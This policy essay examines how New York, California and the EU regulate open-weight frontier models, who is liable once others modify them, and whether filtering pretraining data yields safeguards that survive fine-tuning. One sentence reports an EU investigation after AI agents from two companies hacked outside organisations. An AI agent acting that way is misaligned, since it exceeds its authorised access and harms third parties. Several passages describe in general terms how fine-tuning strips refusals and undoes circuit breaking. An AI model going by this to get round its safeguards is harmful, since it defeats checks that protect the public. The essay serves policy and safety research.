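When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, she had already agreed with the legislature to change it. The version she signed prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would place broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

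Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeals the first signed version entirely and replaces it with rules close to California's, without the release ban. The new rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The first version was due to take effect 90 days after signature, so it was apparently law, at least formally, for about a week in March.

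New York's amended RAISE Act requires the same kinds of framework and transparency report as SB 53, but a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these fines are lower than in the original proposal and that the final act does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

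New York's act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the state's financial services department. The statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the act gives the office no authority to refuse one because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The office can also make further rules, including new reporting and publication requirements, but this power over disclosure falls short of a power to forbid a release.

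Hochul's memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of its knowledge. The amended act does not include that language, but it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which would matter to a company whose weights anyone can alter. The act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

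### The 2026 changes that open-source developers sought

Open-source developers were also pressing California to change laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. These laws had the same problem as the first shutdown clause, because they were written as if a company stays in control of its product.

*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the clearest success, a revision to California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 (AB 1043). The act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts at all. The law also seemed to apply to people who had merely contributed code. After open-source groups objected, legislators wrote the revision, AB 1856, which limits the duties to stand-alone consumer applications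 and operating systems. Under it, a distributor no longer counts as an operating system provider if its licence lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify the software.

Slater concludes that a developer's duties should match what it knows and controls. This is a sensible rule for age checks, because app stores and device makers can still carry them out. It works less well for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because once the developer has given up control, there may be no one else who can take over the duty.

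The dispute over the California AI Transparency Act concerned open-weight models more directly. The act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires providers of generative AI to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio that identify them as AI-generated. A provider that learned that a licensee had disabled this function had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected to the revocation rule in SB 1000, a proposed rewrite of the act. They argued that open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable so that people can safely build on shared work. They proposed that developers instead describe good practice in their documentation, and pointed out that the law already applied directly to anyone who modified and deployed a system.

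Not all open-source advocates agreed. Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters to send to their senators, accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing". The companies do overstate the point, because the GNU General Public License, one of the best-known open-source licences, terminates for users who break its terms. But MIT and similar licences have no term that ends them over a missing disclosure. Even after a valid revocation, the file would remain on the user's computer, and only a court order might stop its use.

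By August the draft had changed. According to The Build's *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a developer licensing its system would have to require by contract that the system stay compliant. This duty applies at release, and a developer can meet it by choosing suitable licence terms, although a standard MIT licence would not be enough.

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that it rewrote the obligations concerning licensees. SB 1000 also removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the act now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Small open-weight developers that were previously exempt may now have to comply.

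### The duties compared

The table covers the laws on catastrophic risk discussed earlier. Its last column shows what a developer can still do once anyone can download the weights.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before release** | | | | |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Large developers | Large developers | Possible |
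| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes, including after modification | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | Possible, but too late to prevent release |
| Make harm traceable to the model | Reasonable care, where possible | No | No | **Hard** |
| File ownership and contact details | No | No | Large developers | Possible |
| **At release** | | | | |
| Withhold a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Only if the developer's framework promises it | Only if the developer's framework promises it | **Impossible** |
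| Publish a transparency report | No, but a compliance statement to the attorney general within 30 days | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| **After release** | | | | |
| Report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | **Hard** to learn of them |
| Commission a yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Possible |
| Shut the model down | Copies the developer controls | No | No | Possible for those copies, **impossible** for the rest |

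## How the European Union treats open models

The EU AI Act partly exempts open releases, whereas California and New York impose the same duties whether or not a developer publishes its weights. The exemption removes some paperwork, and a developer loses it once its model counts as posing systemic risk.

### What every provider owes and what open releases escape

The Act's duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider need not be European or charge money. The Commission's guidelines on the Act (2025) add that uploading a model to a public repository counts as putting it on the market, and that the developer is then the provider, not the site that stores the file. A developer can stay outside the rules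 by clearly excluding the EU in its terms. If it does, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators and to give companies that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of what they trained the model on. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

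| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification and safety duties | No | No | Yes |

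According to the guidelines, the exemption exists because open models help research and the European economy, and because publishing a model's weights, architecture and instructions already provides much of the transparency that documentation is for. But weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright and summary duties still apply.

Transparency is also a poor reason to excuse anyone from safety duties, because letting outsiders inspect a model doesn't make it less useful to an attacker. The exemption therefore doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

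### What counts as open

The Commission's guidelines set three conditions. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. The provider must not charge for any of this. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The provider can keep the training data secret, so a model may qualify even if it doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition.

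A licence may require users to credit the developer, or to pass the model on under the same terms. It does not qualify if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users or for particular commercial purposes. Under the guidelines, a developer may verify who is downloading the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate, whereas traditional open-source licences do not restrict uses.

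A provider loses the exemption if it charges for the download, if commercial users have to pay, if the model works only with paid support, or if people can reach it only through the provider's own paid or advertising-funded site. Requiring personal data in exchange for access also ends the exemption, unless the data serves only the model's security. A provider can sell optional extras, such as support contracts and premium versions, and keep the exemption.

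The MIT licence, under which DeepSeek released R1, easily qualifies as open. It lets anyone use, change, distribute and sell copies, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. DeepSeek charges for running its models on its own servers, but this service is optional because anyone can download the weights for free. Unless the Commission designates R1 as posing systemic risk, DeepSeek must provide a copyright policy and a training summary, but doesn't need technical documentation or an EU representative. It has until 2 August 2027 to meet these two duties because R1 came out before they took effect in August 2025.

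Kimi K3's licence does not qualify for the open-source exemption because it requires a separate agreement with high-revenue companies that sell access to the model. This closely resembles the guidelines' example of a separate commercial licence for a specific use. Moonshot therefore has to document the model as a closed developer would, although most people can use it freely. It would have to do so under any licence if training took more than 10^25 operations, which is likely for a model of this size. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also fails to qualify, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. The 405-billion-weight version is above the compute threshold, so it would not be exempt under any licence.

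### Safety duties once the weights are public

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test for systemic risk. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four further duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating its risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack. The Act words these duties the same way for open and closed models, but publishing a model changes what its provider can do to fulfil each duty.

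Of the requirements, evaluation makes the most sense for an open model, provided it happens before release. It must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. A serious test of an open model would also cover versions with the refusals removed, as SB 1047 would have required.

Mitigation is harder because an open provider has to do most of it before releasing the model. After that, the provider can do little more than warn users and offer a safer version.

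The duty to report incidents only partly fits open models. The guidelines cover incidents in which a model directly or indirectly causes harm such as a death or serious property damage, and an open model can cause such harm as easily as a closed one. But the Act also expects providers to keep track of incidents, and the provider of an open model will learn of most misuse only from the press, the police or the victims. The guidelines also treat the theft of weights as a reportable breach, which is irrelevant when anyone may download them.

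Securing an open model's weights matters until release, because a leak could put the model into circulation before its developer finishes testing it. After release, protecting those weights is pointless, but the developer still has to protect its unreleased models and the systems it uses to publish new versions.

Another difficulty is when the Commission can step in. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* analysis summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission can order restrictions on a closed model after launch, but an order on an open model has to come before publication to have much effect. The Commission's best opportunity is therefore the informal cooperation that its guidelines encourage during training, especially since providers must notify it of a systemic-risk model while they are still developing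 it (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

### The Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code advises developers of open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. It acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor once the weights are released, and encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies and people using the model.

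The Code's security commitment requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. It exempts models less capable than one already available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them. Each release of a strong open model therefore lowers the security that the Code requires for weaker closed models.

Signing the Code has practical benefits. The European Commission focuses on whether a signatory follows the Code, and may count this in the company's favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must explain how its own methods meet the Act, and may face more requests for information and access to its models. Among publishers of open weights, Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

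### What the Commission can enforce and what it has done

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers and refusals of access can also lead to fines (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to 2027 and 2028 but did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

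The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with technical discussions. Its formal powers are for cases those discussions do not resolve, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Cornelißen adds that most went to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. Some recipients may well publish open weights, but the Commission did not release a list of them.

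The most prominent cases since then concern closed models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission asked both companies in November for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices. As of early December, the Commission had not announced any order or fine over an open-weight model.

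European bodies are nevertheless testing Chinese open-weight models, for research rather than enforcement. The Commission's Joint Research Centre runs them on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing a couple of them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that safety and security are not the main focus of the research centre's study.

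Acting on the results would be harder. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open model, and European hosts would probably stop offering it, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded. A fine is more practical against Meta, which has a large business in Europe, than against a laboratory whose only European presence is a page on Hugging Face. Staffing also limits enforcement, since the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people, according to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* analysis.

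### Is the exemption too wide or too narrow?

The argument that the exemption for open models is too wide is based on how much the Act leaves developers to decide. An opinion article in Transformer complains that developers alone choose whether to publish weights, without a shared standard. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 to run more safety tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss and published no comparable evaluations. If a model is below the systemic-risk threshold, as R1 is, releasing it under an open licence also exempts the developer from giving regulators its test results.

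Defenders of the exemption reply that it does not remove any safety duty. A closed model with R1's training compute would not have to undergo a systemic-risk evaluation either, so the complaint is mostly about the threshold. The guidelines also expressly exclude the compute used to train a distillation "teacher" from the count. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, and it can test a downloadable model without the developer's help. This reply is good on safety testing but weaker on the EU representative. Regulators most need a local contact when a provider is a foreign laboratory with no office in Europe, and a company of DeepSeek's size could easily afford one.

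The opposite complaint is that few developers can use the exemption. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* calls its conditions "stringent". Kimi K3's licence has a revenue clause, but researchers can still inspect the weights as thoroughly as they could under an MIT licence. If transparency justifies the exemption, a clause aimed at large hosting companies should not disqualify a model. Small developers can also object that they still have to write a copyright policy and a training summary, even when they give their work away.

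Defenders of the conditions can point to the Act's economic reason for exempting open models, which is that European companies can build on them freely. A licence that requires successful companies to get the developer's permission limits that freedom, and a developer that expects income from those companies can pay for documentation. The copyright duties have a separate justification, since authors cannot tell from the weights whether a developer used their work. The transparency objection still applies to the rule that makes documentation for regulators depend on commercial terms, because regulators learn as much from the weights of Kimi K3 as they would if Moonshot dropped its revenue clause.

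## Who answers for a model that others have modified

After a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone else can modify the model and publish the altered version. If a criminal uses that version in an attack, a court or regulator has to decide whether the developer, the modifier or only the criminal should answer for it. People commonly cite the developer's loss of control both as a reason to regulate before release and as a reason to oppose liability afterwards.

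### Two arguments from lost control

The arguments draw on four premises:

1. Changing a finished model costs very little compared with training it.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. The developer cannot recall the copies.
4. It is fair to impose a duty on someone only for things that person controls.

The case for acting before release needs the first three. If strangers can cheaply make a model more dangerous and nobody can call it back, the law's last good chance to prevent harm comes just before publication. (The argument also assumes that some models are dangerous enough to justify the trouble, which is a matter for evidence.)

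Opponents of liability argue that a developer does not control later versions of its model, so making it pay for harm they cause would be unfair. They add that the developer's only sure protection would be to keep the weights private, so liability would work as a ban on open models. Policy analysts quoted in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal et al., 2023) opposed liability in the EU's AI Act because "developers cannot realistically monitor for and prevent misuse once they release a model".

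The two conclusions are compatible. A law could require tests before release and then, if the model passed, protect its developer from lawsuits over what other people did with it.

### Cheap changes and permanent copies

Suppose a company fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens, adjusting all of its 405 billion weights. At six operations per weight for each token, this takes

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^10 ≈ 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

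Meta's original training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the fine-tuning uses about 0.06% of that. The fine-tuning's 10 billion tokens are also 0.06% of the 15.6 trillion on which Meta trained the model, because the model's size cancels out. If the company's chips worked as efficiently as Meta's, the fine-tuning would take about 20,000 chip-hours, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour or $80,000 at $4. A start-up, a university department or a well-funded criminal group could afford that.

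Adding a lot of knowledge to a model can take trillions of tokens and cost millions of dollars, so the first premise does not hold for every change. But the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that minimal fine-tuning or extra software around a model can often improve its performance on a task significantly. The best ways to draw out an ability may become clear only after release. These points support the premise, but they also weaken the case for relying on pre-release tests, which may underestimate what later versions can do.

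On the second premise, AISI concludes that people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. This finding applies to current methods. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would last, but according to Ramakrishnan they have not yet succeeded.

The third premise is the strongest. Download sites and hosts can remove a model, which would deter casual users, but private copies would remain.

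These three premises make a good case about timing, but they do not settle whether the law should require a test, a disclosure or a decision not to publish, or who should pay if something goes wrong.

### Does a duty require control?

The fourth premise conflates control over a copy with control over the decision to publish. A carmaker can be liable when badly designed brakes fail, even though it has no control over a car it has sold. An open-weight developer likewise has full control over the release until it happens.

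Under American negligence law, a developer can owe a duty of care when it decides to release a model. An injured person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so. Ramakrishnan cites the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American tort law (the law of civil wrongs), under which people ordinarily owe this duty when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. What counts as reasonable depends largely on what the defendant could foresee. If a developer's own tests show that its model can plan an attack on a hospital network, the developer can foresee that kind of misuse without knowing who will attempt it.

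*Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that being able to foresee a general kind of harm can help establish a duty, but objects that this does not show how a court should divide fault among several parties. An attack with an altered open model might involve the developer, the modifier, a host and the attacker. The paper warns that without a method for dividing fault, victims may go without compensation or developers may face wildly unpredictable claims.

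One formula for negligence, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) mentions as debated, compares the risk with what it would cost to avoid it:

conduct is negligent if P × L > B

P is the probability of harm, L the size of the loss, and B the burden of the precaution, including any benefits it would sacrifice. A release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected loss (P × L) of $10 million. If the developer could have trained the dangerous ability out of the model for $2 million, releasing the model without doing so was negligent. If the only effective precaution was to keep the weights private, B would include the research and business that an open release makes possible. A court might then excuse the release if those benefits were worth more than $10 million.

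Liability for modified models need not work as a ban on releasing them. Negligence would expose only a developer that had failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability, which applies without any fault, would come close to a ban if it covered every later version, because a developer could not escape it by being careful. Ramakrishnan rejects such a rule with the example of a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. A patient who receives a wrong diagnosis may have a good claim against the university, but hardly against the original developer, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. The range of possible modifications is also so wide that a developer would struggle to foresee or insure against them all.

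Opponents of liability can fairly reply that nobody knows where courts would draw that line. Ramakrishnan concedes that the proper extent of liability for foreseeable misuse or modification is unclear even under negligence, but calls the view that developers should have none at all indefensible. Andrew Ng, whose teaching company opposed SB 1047, has argued that liability should arise only from applications built for particular customers, not from the underlying models. Ng's rule suits the case of the misdiagnosed patient, because the university chose the use and could have tested the model for it. It works badly when an attacker has a private copy, because there is no application builder to hold liable.

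A claim could also rest on product liability, which covers businesses that sell or distribute defective products. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, though a federal court in Florida held in 2025, in a case against Character Technologies, that a chatbot was one. An article in Lawfare argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Even if courts do so, Ramakrishnan expects many open releases not to be covered, because product liability applies to commercial sale or distribution. Negligence is therefore the safer basis for a claim against a developer that gives its weights away.

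### When a criminal comes between

A developer can answer a negligence claim by arguing that someone else's act, which lawyers call an intervening act, broke the chain of causation. A deliberate crime could well qualify. The *Restatement* advises judges to be wary of letting juries blame ordinary sellers for what customers do. Courts have ruled, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers hold a driving licence, even though some buyers will drive recklessly. If courts treated models the same way, a developer would rarely be liable for crimes committed with them.

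However, under another rule in the *Restatement*, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was negligent because that crime was likely. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which the Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer that knowingly published a model capable of guiding someone through making such a weapon would seem to be in a worse position, because the developer itself would have handed over the dangerous thing. But unlike anthrax, a general-purpose model has thousands of lawful uses. Most open-weight models are more like cars in this respect, and courts would probably treat them that way.

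*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would let developers use the intervening-act defence only when a user defeats their safeguards by sophisticated means. Otherwise, a company could adopt weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. This test is reasonable when users trick a hosted chatbot. For open weights, a more useful test would be what the developer knew about the model's abilities when it released the weights, because anyone who downloads the model can alter its safeguards.

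Proving which model an attacker used may be harder for a victim than showing that the developer owed a duty of care, because a private copy may leave no logs. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Courts sometimes accept weaker evidence of causation when a defendant's negligence is clear, which would help some victims. Gopal and colleagues expected that if someone used an altered model to cause a pandemic, the law would hold the unknown modifier liable and probably not the developer. Victims would then have little chance of compensation, because they could not identify the person to sue.

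A successful claim might not help much either, because damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns. Ramakrishnan adds that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing their own models' risks, and concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed. The fourth premise therefore fails as an objection to liability, but the weaknesses of lawsuits strengthen the argument for acting earlier.

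### When a modifier becomes responsible

Lawmakers can also put duties on those who modify a model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare this with regulating the original developer and with relying on voluntary guidance and existing tort law. There are many modifiers, and they may not know enough about the underlying model to find the risks they have created. Original developers have more resources but cannot predict every change. Williams and colleagues expect rules on original developers to be necessary, and would add duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also suggest requiring original developers to restrict what others may change. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can enforce such limits there, but one that releases the weights can only write them into a licence.

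SB 1047 and the European Commission's guidelines both used computing power to decide when a modifier takes on a developer's duties.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier becomes responsible at | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million | More than one third of the original training compute |
| Tokens needed for a model with 405 billion weights | About 12.3 trillion | About 5.2 trillion for Llama 3.1 |
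| Modifier's duties below the line | None under the bill | None as a provider |
| Modifier's duties above the line | Those of any developer of a covered model | Mainly limited to the modification, plus safety duties if the original posed systemic risk |

Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, a modifier would have taken on duties only by meeting both the compute and the cost condition. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary published while the bill was pending, stressed the $10 million cost figure, which no agency could have changed. But at the prices used for Llama, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost roughly $50 million to $100 million, so someone could have spent $40 million on fine-tuning without taking on any duties. The $10 million floor would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper or a state agency lowered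 the compute threshold, as it could have done from 2027.

The bill would also have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already covered. Llama 3.1 405B was not covered, so fine-tuning it could not have made anyone responsible under the bill.

The European Commission bases its one-third rule on the idea that a modifier should answer for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. The fine-tuning in the 10-billion-token example uses 0.06% of Llama's original compute, about one five-hundredth of the rule's threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

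A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute, and cannot estimate it, has to use a fixed limit of one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. The second limit can be far below one third of the actual compute, so a developer's secrecy can sharply lower the limit for people who modify its model. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a modifier who knows this can use up to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on 4.9 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had kept its training data size secret and modifiers could not estimate the total, the limit would have been about 150 billion tokens.

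In the EU, a modifier who passes the computing threshold in the European Commission's guidelines has to document only the changes and the new data, not the whole model. The Commission notes that the guidelines are not legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A court could therefore give more weight to how much a modification changed the risk than to how much computing it used.

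### Hard cases

A modifier might lightly fine-tune a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, then publish it. The fine-tuning uses far less compute than either threshold, so the modifier takes on no duties under either scheme. SB 1047 would still have required the original developer to consider such changes before release. The Commission shifts responsibility to the modifier after very large modifications because the original provider could not reasonably foresee their effect on risk, which implies that smaller changes remain the original provider's responsibility.

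Holding the original developer responsible is partly sensible, because the developer can anticipate this change and test for it. But it leaves the modifier, who acted deliberately, with no special duty. Ordinary negligence law could still apply, since SB 1047 expressly left other laws in force, but only if someone could identify the modifier. The amount of compute used in a modification is also a poor guide to how much danger it added. A narrower rule could cover people who knowingly publish dangerous models without their safeguards, whatever the modification cost, with an exception for legitimate safety research. It would apply to the few modifiers who cause concern without burdening the thousands who adapt models for ordinary work, though it would do little about anonymous modifiers.

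If a company trained Llama 3.1 405B on another 6 trillion tokens of scientific data, it would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 38% of the original compute, and spend some $24 million to $48 million. In the EU, the company would become the provider of the new model. Because Llama's training exceeded the systemic-risk threshold, the company would also have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. Shifting responsibility is fair in this case, because the company chose the data, can afford to test the result and decides whether to release it. Under SB 1047's figures, the company would have stayed below the fine-tuning threshold even if the original model had been covered.

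The result is less satisfactory if two companies each add 3 trillion tokens in turn. Each uses about 19% of the original compute, so neither crosses the one-third line, although the final model has had the same amount of extra training. The overview of SB 1047's amendments addresses this problem, explaining that a person would have had duties only after personally using the full threshold amount, and that common-law standards would prevent people from coordinating to stay below it. However, two unconnected companies would not be coordinating, and each might reasonably believe that someone else was responsible.

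It is harder still to say who answers for a distilled model, because it is a separate model trained on the first model's answers. SB 1047 defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of an existing covered model, so distillation into new weights would not have counted as fine-tuning, however much of the original's ability it copied. The original developer would still have had to explain how its testing addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model. In the EU, a company that distills someone else's model and puts the result on the market is the provider of the new model. If a provider distills its own model, the result appears to be part of the same lifecycle under the Commission's broad definition of a model, so the provider's continuing duties would extend to it.

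Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. If so, it would be odd to hold Anthropic responsible for a model that Moonshot trained, named and chose to publish. The article also argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Anthropic could at least look for suspicious bulk requests, but the publisher of an open model could not, because the distiller could run the model privately. The objection to holding original developers liable for later versions is strongest in cases like this, because the distiller makes its own decision to release, which the law can regulate directly.

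### Closed models also escape control

Defenders of open weights object that closed developers lose control of their models too. Ramakrishnan calls the protections on closed models "decidedly imperfect", and customers who fine-tune a model through an API can weaken its safety training. Mark MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, uses the same facts to argue for including open models in safety reviews. If developers were excused from providing safeguards because others can remove them, closed developers would be excused too.

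A closed developer can still intervene when a customer alters a model on its servers, if it has enough staff and monitoring to notice the problem. The Commission's guidelines suggest that who counts as having modified such a model may depend partly on who controls the weights, so a closed developer might remain responsible for some of its customers' changes.

Theft puts a closed developer in nearly the same position as an open one, because the developer cannot recall the stolen copies or monitor their use. Product liability would not apply, since the developer neither sold nor distributed the model, but the developer could be liable for negligence if it had protected the weights carelessly. A court would then examine the precautions the developer took before losing control of the weights, as it would for an open release. The risk of theft therefore supports strong security duties for closed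 developers but does not excuse open ones from care. Good security can also make theft unlikely, whereas publication makes the weights available to everyone.

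## Safeguards that outlast release and developers' own release conditions

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so any protection must be in place before release and survive other people's changes to the weights. Refusals trained into a model do not survive those changes. Researchers are therefore trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, and some developers have set conditions that a model must meet before they release it.

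### Refusing and not knowing

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. Developers teach it to refuse harmful requests later, with much less training. If a model was trained on thousands of virology papers and then taught to decline questions about dangerous viruses, its weights still hold what it learned from those papers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes such later training as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more training can expose those abilities again.

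If the developer removes papers containing dangerous knowledge before pretraining, the model doesn't learn it, so stripping away later safeguards can't expose it. Anyone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to find suitable texts and pay for the training. This filtering is promising for specialised science because the important facts appear in only a small share of documents.

Some methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model instead, but O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training consistently undo them. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of text.)

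### The filtering experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and others on a version without material on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. A program searched every document for terms common in that literature, such as "pathogen". In the main part of training, the researchers dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. For the shorter final part, they also tried a less strict filter, in which a small language model checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

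They measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading stayed about the same as the unfiltered model's.

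The researchers then trained the filtered models further on biology papers. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still lacked most of the filtered-out knowledge. The best safeguards added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Further training on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model for its own work, didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid "circuit breaking", a safeguard that disrupts how a finished model processes harmful topics.

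Three hundred million tokens is about 0.06% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is a small amount, and that anyone able to run a short fine-tuning could probably afford a longer one. They suspect that the main obstacle would be finding good text. The biology questions came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and texts for building a weapon would be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of this text it would take to undo the filtering.

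Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. On a set of 1,000 questions, filtered models did well once they could read a summary of the relevant paper. A model connected to a search engine could also use facts it never learned. Circuit breaking helped here, and generally worked better when combined with filtering, but no combination worked in every test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the facts with a search tool could read them without the model. This is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a long project in which the hard part is understanding and combining many papers.

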